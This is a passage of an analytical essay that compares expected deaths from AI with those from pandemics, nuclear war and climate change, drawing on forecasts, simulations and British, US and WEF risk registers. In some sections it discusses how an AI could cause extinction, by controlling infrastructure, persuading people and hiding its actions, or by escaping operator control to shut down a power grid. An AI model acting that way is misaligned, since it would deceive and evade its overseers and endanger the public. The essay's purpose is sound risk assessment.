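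Respondents to the 2008 Oxford poll gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a million deaths by the end of the century. Samotsvety later gave the same probability for a period of only ten years. Samotsvety's panel was tiny and the Oxford respondents were a different kind of group, so the comparison isn't good evidence of how opinion in general has changed.

AI's place behind war and pandemics in the Samotsvety table also does not show where it would rank on expected deaths. A 23% chance of war killing one million people contributes 230,000 expected deaths, and a 0.003% chance of human extinction contributes slightly more. The panel did not estimate deaths beyond the first million, and those deaths could easily reverse the order.

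Seven volunteers who know one another are no substitute for experts on war, disease or AI. Their individual estimates, which Samotsvety published with comments, are more useful for showing what the disagreements are about. For AI, much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence will arrive within the decade and which wars to blame on AI. The results were somewhat unwelcome even to the forecasters, who remarked in their write-up on how high the risk of war came out and how little attention it gets in their circles.

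The two sources are not fully independent, either. Comments from the 2024 panel cite Metaculus figures for AI catastrophe and for wars between the United States and China and between Russia and NATO, although Grilo notes that several Samotsvety forecasters had expressed concerns about relying on Metaculus's community predictions.

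## Death records and physical models

Surveys, tournaments and forecasting panels collect opinions. For pandemics, wars and climate change, researchers can instead estimate average annual deaths from past deaths or from models of how the harm would come about. Nobody can do this for AI yet, so the useful question is how high AI's risk would have to be to match the other hazards.

### Pandemics

Even the death toll of a recent pandemic is uncertain. Governments reported 5.42 million deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. The World Health Organization (WHO) found that 14.8 million more people died from all causes in those years than expected from earlier trends. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate that 11 to 12 million of these excess deaths were directly due to the disease.

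A century of records contains too few large pandemics to give a reliable average, so Madhav and colleagues simulated more of them. They drew each outbreak's starting conditions at random from ranges based on past outbreaks, then modelled its spread through the world's population, including the effects of travel, medical care and public health measures. They simulated the next year 100,000 times. In these simulations, influenza and coronavirus pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, while Ebola and similar diseases killed 26,000.

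These are their probabilities for influenza and coronavirus pandemics:

| Deaths in one pandemic | Chance in any one year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

Few years have a death toll near the average. About half of the simulated outbreaks kill roughly 120 people, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all the deaths.

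This estimate includes smaller pandemics, which moves AI from well above pathogens to below them in the tournament figures. The worst pandemic that Madhav and colleagues expect in a thousand years kills about 220 million people, under 3% of humanity. Nearly all their expected deaths therefore come from pandemics too small to count as catastrophes in the XPT, which required a tenth of humanity to die. At 2.5 million deaths a year, pandemics would kill about 195 million people between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters' figures implied between 44 and 100 million expected deaths from AI over the same period. Counting smaller AI disasters would narrow the gap, but they would have to kill more than a million people a year on average to close it.

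Madhav and colleagues call their estimate of 2.5 million deaths a year a lower bound, because it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases, unknown diseases and the deaths that continue after a pandemic virus settles into the population. But an earlier paper, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), *Pandemic risk*, estimated about 720,000 deaths a year from influenza pandemics, less than half of the 1.6 million in the simulations. The simulations are also least reliable for the largest pandemics, when governments might impose drastic quarantines or whole societies might collapse.

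Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19 at 2 to 3%, and cite 6.5 million reported deaths from Covid-19. But their tables give a 4.5% chance of a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths, and the chance falls to 2 to 3% only at roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. Perhaps they were including Covid-19's unreported deaths in the comparison.

### Why the largest events dominate the average

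Historical records offer a check on the simulations. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had a known death toll. They measured each one's intensity, meaning the share of the world's population that it killed per year. Above a certain size, the intensities followed a power law:

P(intensity ≥ x) ∝ x^(−a), with a ≈ 0.71.

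With this exponent, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare, so it contributes about twice as much to the average. In general, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the contribution to expected deaths by 10^(1−a). If a is below 1, the contributions keep growing, and the average depends mostly on the curve's upper limit, which can't exceed the world's population.

The frequency of epidemics also changes over time. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza could be expected once every 91 years when it happened, but once every 400 years now. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible in the coming decades, the interval would fall to 127 years. Their curve describes epidemics that occurred without effective vaccines or treatments, so it may overstate the danger from diseases that medicine can now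 prevent or treat.

War deaths also have a heavy-tailed distribution. One published value of a for them is 1.6, which makes a war ten times as deadly about forty times as rare, so each tenfold step in size contributes a quarter as much to the average death toll as the one before. Fits to the total deaths of whole wars have also given values below 1, in which case the largest possible wars would dominate the average. Even if a is 1.6, a long peaceful stretch makes war look safer than it is. The Second World War, which killed at least 70 million people, adds at least 700,000 deaths a year to an average over the past hundred years but none to an average over the past eighty.

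A yearly death estimate for war based on the historical record is unreliable. The record also contains no war in which two nuclear powers used their full arsenals, so estimating the deaths from such a war requires physical models.

### From nuclear detonations to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires with its flash of heat and its blast damage. If there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes out the soot that stays low, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain there for years, spreading around the world and blocking sunlight. The ground then cools, rainfall drops and crops fail. In a severe nuclear winter, according to the science magazine Eos, temperatures could fall by nearly 10 °C within two or three years, and sunlight at the surface could fall by about 75%.

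In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people this chain of events would leave without food. They assumed that countries stopped trading food, fed people half of the grain normally given to livestock, and shared what they had in the way that kept the most people alive.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of humanity without food |
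|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

All rows but the last describe a war between India and Pakistan, with larger weapons in some rows. The last row describes a war involving the United States, Russia and several of their allies and rivals. The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who were living in 2010 in the countries studied.

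Famine causes most of the deaths in every row. Even the largest war would directly kill about 5% of humanity, half the XPT's threshold for a catastrophe, though fallout and the breakdown of supplies would add to that. With the full famine, a war between India and Pakistan could pass the threshold. So the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by that definition depends heavily on how much soot rises and what the survivors can eat, as well as on the chance of war.

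On the superforecasters' probabilities, nuclear weapons cause more expected deaths than AI if catastrophes with survivors kill more than about 14% of humanity on average. In the 2022 modelling results, every war that passes the one-tenth threshold kills at least that share, and most kill far more. If those results are right, nuclear weapons rank first in expected deaths, unless AI catastrophes that leave survivors are much deadlier than nuclear ones.

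### The dispute over soot

The most contested step is whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the work of two groups that modelled a regional war. Mills and colleagues, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two American universities, found that the war would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found smaller effects on the climate and no nuclear winter. The groups disagreed about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city.

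In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, the Los Alamos group modelled the rise of the fireball and the spread of the fire, and then the global climate. By one calculation, the two sides of the dispute differ by a factor of almost seventy in their estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton of explosive power. Dividing the soot in the worst scenario by seventy leaves about 2 million tonnes, less than half the amount in the mildest scenario.

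A later study suggests how both could be right about different cities. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* combined a model of individual fire plumes with a global climate model to simulate a war with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. According to ZME Science, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if the fires burned in dense urban areas, and hardly at all if they burned only in suburbs.

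Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because a nuclear first strike makes less sense if the resulting famine would reach the attacker. That interest is a reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but it isn't evidence of how much of a modern city would burn.

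Congress requested an independent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided saying which group was more credible. It found that the steps involving fire, soot and human responses were the most uncertain. It also thought a war would probably use about half of an arsenal, whereas some earlier studies had assumed all of it. The largest war it proposed for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the worst case above. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

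### The dispute over food

In the 2022 team's results, the number of famine deaths depends heavily on how survivors behave. In the scenario with 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people have no food after two years if each country keeps what it grows. The same harvest would be enough for everybody if the world shared its food equally, gave people all the crops it now feeds to livestock and wasted no food at home.

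Perfect sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the team also assumed that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and that nobody would scale up foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein grown from bacteria. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the worst scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot, both with and without trade. They concluded that new foods and continued trade together could potentially feed the whole world.

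That conclusion describes what would be physically possible. Achieving it would require ships, fuel, factories and governments willing to export food while their own citizens fear running out. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, found that many countries would lose between 50 and 100% of their food imports after such a loss of sunlight. The two studies are compatible because the first assumes that trade continues. The death toll would probably be well above zero but well below the 2022 figures for the same amount of soot.

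### A yearly figure for one nuclear war

Multiplying a scenario by its probability gives its expected deaths per year. Take the war between India and Pakistan that puts 16 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Bombs and famine together kill about 980 million people. The nuclear specialists' forecast for wars with more than ten million deaths works out at about 0.25% a year. If every such war were of this kind:

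0.25% × 980 million ≈ 2.4 million deaths a year.

If the Los Alamos group is right about soot, or the world manages to feed itself, only the 52 million direct deaths remain, and expected deaths fall to 130,000 a year. Using the superforecasters' probability of war, which was a fifth of the specialists', lowers that to about 26,000. Estimates for the same war therefore range from 26,000 to 2.4 million expected deaths a year. Most of that range comes from disagreement about the famine, and the rest from disagreement about the probability of war.

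The example is not an estimate for nuclear war as a whole, because some wars would be smaller and a war between the United States and Russia could be several times as deadly. Its highest figure is still close to the 2.5 million from pandemics.

### Climate deaths and the requirement of suddenness

WHO projects that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat alone, a figure it first published in 2014. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that higher temperatures would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if emissions stayed high enough to warm the world by about 4 °C. That averages roughly a million a year, with most of the deaths late in the century.

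Deaths spread out like this hardly count toward thresholds such as the Samotsvety panel's one million deaths in one year or the XPT's tenth of humanity in five years. A hazard that killed 250,000 people every year would meet neither threshold, although it would kill 25 million people in a century. A pandemic that killed 25 million people in one year and then ended would easily meet the panel's threshold.

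It is reasonable to treat sudden deaths differently, because a disaster that kills many people at once can overwhelm hospitals, break supply chains and bring down governments, causing further deaths that a steady loss would not. This is a reason to count those further deaths, but it doesn't justify giving steady deaths a weight of zero, as a threshold does. Climate change may well belong in the same range as nuclear war when hazards are ranked by expected deaths, though it usually comes far below nuclear war on a list of catastrophes.

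### What AI's record contains

The deaths attributed to AI so far are few compared with those from any of these hazards, and most occurred one at a time. They include deaths in crashes of cars that were driving themselves and suicides that families blame on chatbots. Armed forces also use AI to help choose targets, but nobody knows how many of those killed would have lived if officers had chosen the targets unaided. As of October 2026, no known accident or attack involving AI has killed anywhere near a million people.

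Estimating a frequency requires a count of events and a period in which they could have happened. There have been no AI disasters of that size, and the period is hard to define. The systems of 2016 could not have done what people fear from those of 2036, so adding up years of safe operation combines very different systems. By contrast, researchers can still learn something about today's influenza viruses from those of 1918.

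Some people reasonably take the empty record as evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks AI's yearly chance of killing a million people is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The probability of five years without such a disaster is 59% at the high rate and 99.5% at the low rate. After five such years, the person should lower the probability of the high rate from 50% to about 37%. Each further year without a disaster lowers it again.

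But AI might kill nobody in large numbers until it passes some level of ability, and then become very dangerous. If so, there would almost certainly be no mass deaths on record today, just as there would be none if AI will always be safe. Even fifty years without mass deaths would not change the relative odds of these two hypotheses as long as AI stayed below that level. Similarly, nuclear weapons had killed nobody by July 1945, but that record gave no indication of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

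The July 1945 example is somewhat selective, because it picks a technology that turned out to be deadly. Participants in the 2008 Oxford poll feared nanotechnology weapons as much as AI, but so far the empty death record has been a better guide to the danger of those weapons than the participants' fears. An empty record is therefore evidence against claims that today's AI systems are already killing on a large scale or are about to. Estimates of the danger from later systems depend almost entirely on whether people expect AI to become much more capable, and on what they think it would then do.

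### Judging AI by mechanism

One way to assess a hazard without a record is to ask exactly how it could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes trying this with two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by looking for ways an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to cause extinction.

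The team ruled out nuclear weapons as a way for an AI to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. The team found pathogens more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but industry could make enough of much stronger greenhouse gases, a few hundred million tonnes, to leave nowhere habitable.

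In the team's view, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after society had collapsed and could no longer support it

The team judged extinction to be very hard to achieve but not impossible, and thought it could not happen by accident, but gave no probability. Their requirement of a deliberate aim is open to question, since an AI that made the planet uninhabitable for some other purpose would kill people just as surely. An AI that lacked even one of the four requirements could still kill a great many people and leave survivors, which would put its disasters in the middle of the exceedance curve rather than at the far end.

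### Whether past deaths make extinction vanishingly unlikely

A stronger argument from the death record is that extinction is so far beyond anything in history that its probability must be tiny. For example, one calculation based on past war deaths puts the yearly chance of a war causing human extinction at about 6 in 100 trillion.

Such an estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve beyond the last data point. In the worst year of the same record, war killed about 0.3% of humanity. Extinction would need more than three hundred times as many deaths, relative to population. If a year that bad comes once a century, and the power law is extended from there with an exponent of 1.6, the yearly chance of extinction is about one in a million, more than ten million times higher than the earlier estimate. Past deaths cannot show which curve is right that far beyond the data.

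The fitted curve for epidemics does not support the argument. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population should occur at least once every 12,000 years, or nearly a 1% chance per century, even if people needed only a year to develop and begin distributing a vaccine. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the 1918 influenza, and there are good biological reasons to doubt it. But rejecting it for those reasons means accepting that knowledge of a hazard's mechanism can overrule a fitted curve, including one that suggests a low risk.

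Estimates based on a known mechanism can also be tiny if the inputs are small enough. Another calculation estimates the yearly extinction risk from nuclear war by multiplying three probabilities: a 1.3% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2% chance that the world then grows too little food to feed everyone, and a one-in-a-million chance that this leads to extinction. The result is about 1 in 2 billion. The last probability lowers the estimate the most and has the weakest basis. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests how often species die out in an ordinary year. There is no clear reason to expect the same chance after a worldwide failure of the food supply.

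The reply most relevant to AI is that a new cause need not follow the distribution of the old ones. Asteroids, for example, have probably killed fewer than 800 people in the past two centuries, and a curve fitted to those deaths would make an impact that killed a billion people seem practically impossible. Astronomers know that such an impact is more likely than that, though still very unlikely, because they can count craters and track objects in space. Defenders of the argument from war deaths answer that their record comes much closer to extinction, so they have less far to extrapolate. This is a fair defence of their estimate for war, but it doesn't help with AI, because AI's death record is nearly as thin as that of asteroids and nobody has physical evidence comparable to crater counts.

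The estimate for AI then depends heavily on what AI is compared to. If AI is another weapon or machine, past wars and accidents are a natural guide, and they suggest a low risk of extinction. If advanced AI is more like a new species, the better guide may be the history of extinctions, which are often caused by the arrival of a competitor that the victims had no chance to adapt to. The person who calculated the tiny figures for war makes this distinction, and guesses that AI has a 0.001% chance per year of causing extinction up to 2050. That is thousands of times higher than even the 1 in 2 billion for nuclear war. A critic could fairly object to the species comparison, because new species don't usually depend on their competitors to build and power them.

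### How high AI's extinction risk would have to be

AI has no recorded yearly death toll, but one can calculate the yearly extinction probability that would match the toll of another hazard. In a population of 8 billion, a hazard that kills either everyone or no one would need a probability of 0.031% to match the 2.5 million deaths expected each year from pandemics. The table lists the probabilities that match the other death tolls.

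| Hazard and estimate | Expected deaths a year | Extinction risk from AI that would match it, per century |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, simulations by Madhav and colleagues | 2.5 million | 3.1% |
| Regional nuclear war, with famine and the specialists' probability | 2.4 million | 3.1% |
| Climate change, Bressler's estimate with high emissions | 1 million | 1.3% |
| Climate change, WHO projection | 250,000 | 0.3% |
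| Regional nuclear war, without famine and with the superforecasters' probability | 26,000 | 0.03% |

The guess of 0.001% a year is 0.1% a century, which would place AI below everything except the mildest version of nuclear war. The XPT superforecasters' estimate is about 0.5% a century, which would place AI above the WHO projection for climate change but not above pandemics. The AI specialists' estimate is nearly 4%, which would place AI above every hazard in the table. Counting deaths in AI disasters that leave survivors would raise all three positions by an unknown amount.

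## Official and institutional risk assessments

Governments have to decide what to prepare for, even though AI has caused almost no recorded deaths and forecasters disagree widely about its extinction risk. Official assessments use scales of harm that start far below extinction, in one case at a single death. None of three recent assessments, from the United States, Britain and the World Economic Forum, ranks AI first, and the American and British ones do not rank it.

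### The American assessment of 2024

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the worst hazards. The US Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

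Neither definition includes a number of deaths, and the second is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. Under the Act, a permanent AI takeover that left everyone alive could count only as a global catastrophe.

Congress asked for estimates covering the next thirty years. According to PolicyRisk's *Report Required*, a summary of the law, the first report was due by December 2023, and another is due every ten years. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security turned to RAND, a research organisation, for the analysis. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed existing research on the six hazards that the Act names, and estimated likelihood and harm where they thought this was feasible. These are their main findings:

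| Hazard | Most significant harm | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise society, the economy and infrastructure, or disempower humans | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; possible extinction through ecological damage | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
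| Pandemics | Death and illness, then economic and social disruption | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damage to ecosystems | Warming of 2 °C is likely; over 4 °C has a chance below 1% | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to ecosystems, then instability and death | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen; limited on their global effects |
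| Asteroids and comets | Possible extinction | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km across | Geological record and astronomical observations |

The table doesn't give enough information to rank all six hazards by risk. A supereruption is clearly more likely than a 3-kilometre impact, with a chance of about 0.2% over thirty years compared with about 0.0003%. But the table gives no figure for AI, and its range for nuclear war covers almost every possible probability. A reader could rank AI first or last among the six without contradicting the table.

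The AI entry also overlaps with the others, because the first harm Willis and colleagues list for AI is that it makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. Like most lists, the table has no rule for whether the resulting deaths count under AI or under the other hazard.

The table lists extinction as an outcome of nuclear war and asteroids but not of AI, for which the furthest-reaching outcome is human disempowerment. The XPT forecasters, however, associated extinction mainly with AI. The difference may arise because Willis and colleagues were summarising research, and there are decades of modelling on nuclear winter but very little on how AI could cause extinction. *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, notes that the assessment does not identify climate change as an existential risk either, and treats its dangers as mainly local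 and regional.

Willis and colleagues thought that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI were all likely to increase over the next decade, but they could not say with confidence how much the risk from AI would increase. If the government keeps to the ten-year schedule, its next full assessment is due at the end of 2033.

### Sorting hazards by the quality of the evidence

Willis and colleagues charted the hazards by the quality of the evidence and by whether the harm would be regional or global, but did not rank them by risk. The chart shows unaligned artificial general intelligence separately from AI's effects on existing risks. Neither axis measures deaths, so a disaster that killed a billion people across the world and one that killed everyone would both count as global.

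The chart is meant to help governments choose a type of response. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate. Where it is poor, they recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and strategies that can adapt if the uncertainty cannot be reduced.

The possible measures they list for AI come before or during a failure: building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and keeping the ability to modify or withdraw a system. For response and recovery, they list stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war but mark AI "not applicable", because the ways an AI disaster might unfold are too uncertain. Marking AI "not applicable" seems too strict, because food stocks would help survivors of a collapse whatever caused it.

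### How the British register scores harm

British officials plan for the consequences that many disasters share, and they put numbers on the harm. The latest edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the official *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, it contains 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score its impact and likelihood separately.

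The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

| Score | Deaths (impact) | Economic cost (impact) | Chance of happening (likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 1–5% |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Billions | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 25% |

The 2026 edition seems to use the same impact bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes new middle-band scenarios with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions.

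Officials score each of seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5, including deaths, costs, disruption to essential services and damage to the environment, and combine the results into an impact score. The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for attacks.

Each death band's upper limit is five times that of the band below. If the bands continued at that rate, the death of everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, would fall in band 11. Because the scale stops at 5, any death toll from 1,001 to the whole population gets the same score.

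On the 2026 edition's risk grid, a pandemic and a failure of the drinking water supply both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, although up to half the population falls ill in the pandemic scenario. Officials raised the water failure to the top band that year after finding that it would disrupt essential services far more than they had thought.

The cap on impact scores can put hazards in a very different order from expected deaths. Suppose one hazard has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people in Britain within five years, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone there. Both score 5 for impact, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second scores 1, so the first looks much more serious on the grid. The expected deaths are 200 for the first hazard and 69,000 for the second.

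Using a reasonable worst case excludes the most extreme outcomes even earlier. If officials judge it highly unlikely that a hazard would kill everyone, they score a milder version instead. AI leads lists of extinction risk because of the part of the exceedance curve that this rule excludes.

The scores also mainly measure harm within Britain, even when the disaster happens elsewhere. "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" scores 4 for impact, one band below the water failure. Yet by the 2022 famine estimates, a war between India and Pakistan could leave more than a billion people without food. The published list may also understate the nuclear danger because the government omits some highly sensitive scenarios.

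### AI as a chronic risk

AI has no score in the register because the government classes it as a chronic risk. The register covers acute risks, which the guide defines as discrete, time-bound events that need a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks are long-term pressures that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

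The government separates chronic risks from acute ones because estimates of probability and impact work less well for pressures that are continuous and affect many systems at once. AI still affects the register indirectly, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. The guide's example is AI making cyber attacks faster and easier. If such an attack killed people, the deaths would count under cyber attacks, much as deaths from a hotter climate count under heatwaves or floods.

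The "chronic risk" label suits AI's gradual effects, such as more misinformation or economic changes, better than it suits a sudden disaster. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and shut down the electricity grid over a weekend, that would be a discrete event needing an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI was classed as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register at the technology department. The guide to the July edition mentions no new entry for them.

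AI might rank high on the grid if it were included. The Samotsvety panel put the chance of AI causing a million deaths in one year of the next ten at 10%. At a constant rate, that is about 5% over five years, on the line between likelihood scores of 3 and 4. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,600 would be in Britain, well inside the top impact band. AI would then be in the same box as a pandemic, or in the one next to it.

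The XPT superforecasters would place AI much lower. They gave it a 0.01% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, which would score 1 for likelihood. The AI specialists' 0.35% would score 2. Both forecasts concern a far larger disaster than 1,000 British deaths, so they set only a minimum for the likelihood of the smaller one. AI's absence from the grid therefore results from how the government classifies risks, and is not evidence that officials think a sudden AI disaster is unlikely or mild.

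### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI among 33 risks, based on a survey of more than 1,300 experts. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came fifth in severity over the next ten years. Over the next two years it came 30th, as Arab News reported in *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026). No other risk rose as far from the two-year list to the ten-year list.

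| Rank | Next two years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather |
| 2 | Misinformation and disinformation | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse |
| 3 | Societal polarisation | Critical change to Earth systems |
| 4 | Extreme weather | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 5 | Armed conflict involving states | **Adverse outcomes of AI technologies** |
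| 6 | Cyber insecurity | Natural resource shortages |
| 7 | Inequality | Inequality |
| 8 | Erosion of human rights and civic freedoms | Cyber insecurity |
| 9 | Pollution | Societal polarisation |
| 10 | Involuntary migration or displacement | Pollution |

The respondents rated severity, not deaths. Inequality ranks above armed conflict over ten years, and infectious disease is in neither top ten, which would be very unlikely if the lists ranked hazards by how many people they kill suddenly. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and someone who expects it to cause extinction could both rate it extremely severe. AI's place above war in the ten-year list therefore does not show that these experts expect it to kill more people.

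AI's rise from 30th to fifth follows the same pattern as the XPT superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2100, but the Forum's respondents expected the change within ten years.

AI's rank also depends on the form of the question. For 2026 alone, the Forum published the share of respondents who selected each risk, and AI came eighth, with 4%, although it ranked 30th for the next two years. A likely explanation is that a committed minority can give a risk a high rank when respondents select risks, even if most people would rate it as mild. With about 1,300 respondents, 4% is around 50 people, and cyber insecurity, in ninth place, had about a dozen fewer.

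Concern about technology has grown since 2022. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows that only two technological risks reached the top ten in 2022. Cyber insecurity ranked seventh on the two-year list, and adverse technological advances ranked eighth on the ten-year list. The ten-year list now includes three technological risks, which are AI, misinformation and cyber insecurity. Some of the worry about AI probably appears under the other two, so AI's fifth place may understate it.

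### Why officials use short periods and capped scales

The British government has explained most of the choices behind its risk register. When it limited the register to acute risks in 2023, it said this made it more useful to emergency responders. It assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years because it can do so confidently, but attacks over only two because, according to the guide, such threats can change much more quickly. It uses the reasonable worst case to keep preparations proportionate, and progressively wider bands to fit very different risks on one grid.

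A common scale lets officials compare risks as different as a flood and a cyber attack. The top band starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which implies that one death is equivalent to £10 million. Each risk also belongs to a particular department, which has to assess it and can be asked what it has done. A forecast that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 doesn't make anyone responsible for acting on it.

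The cap on deaths is also defensible. Local emergency planners need to know whether a disaster would overwhelm hospitals and mortuaries, but past some point a higher death toll hardly changes what they can do, and they cannot prepare a response to extinction.

This defence works for planning how to respond to disasters, but not for deciding which ones to prevent. Under any cost-benefit rule that counts each death, preventing a disaster that would kill 69 million people is worth far more than preventing one that would kill 2,000. The guide invites businesses and emergency planners to use the scores to "prioritise their actions", and anyone who used them to decide what to prevent would treat those two disasters as equally bad.

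Unprecedented hazards are harder to include in this kind of assessment, whatever the scale. British officials estimate the likelihood of accidents from data, models and expert analysis, and Willis and colleagues found little data and few models for AI. They advise making detailed plans once the evidence is adequate, which is sensible for volcanoes and asteroids because those hazards will be much the same in thirty years. But if AI is harmless until it passes some level of ability, adequate evidence may not arrive until the disaster has begun, and governments would have to prepare for it using forecasts they cannot check.

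## Philosophical arguments for ranking by extinction and the lost future

The British register caps its score for deaths, whereas some philosophers hold that losing humanity's last survivors would be worse than all the deaths before it. If they are right, hazards should be ranked largely by their chance of causing extinction, and AI would come first in most of the long-run forecasts that cover both extinction and smaller catastrophes.

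### Parfit's three outcomes

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this argument at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. According to *Derek Parfit*, a short online profile, he expected most people to think the opposite, a prediction that psychologists have since tested.

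If only the people alive at the time count, the ordinary judgement is correct, because a war that kills 99% of 8 billion people kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills 80 million more. Parfit disagreed because of how much history might follow. In a passage quoted in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023), he wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He compared all that possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

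The argument assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. They would number about eighty million, roughly the population of Germany. If they rebuild and their descendants last for millions of years, the war destroys only a small part of human history, but if they die out within a few generations, the loss is nearly as great as in extinction.

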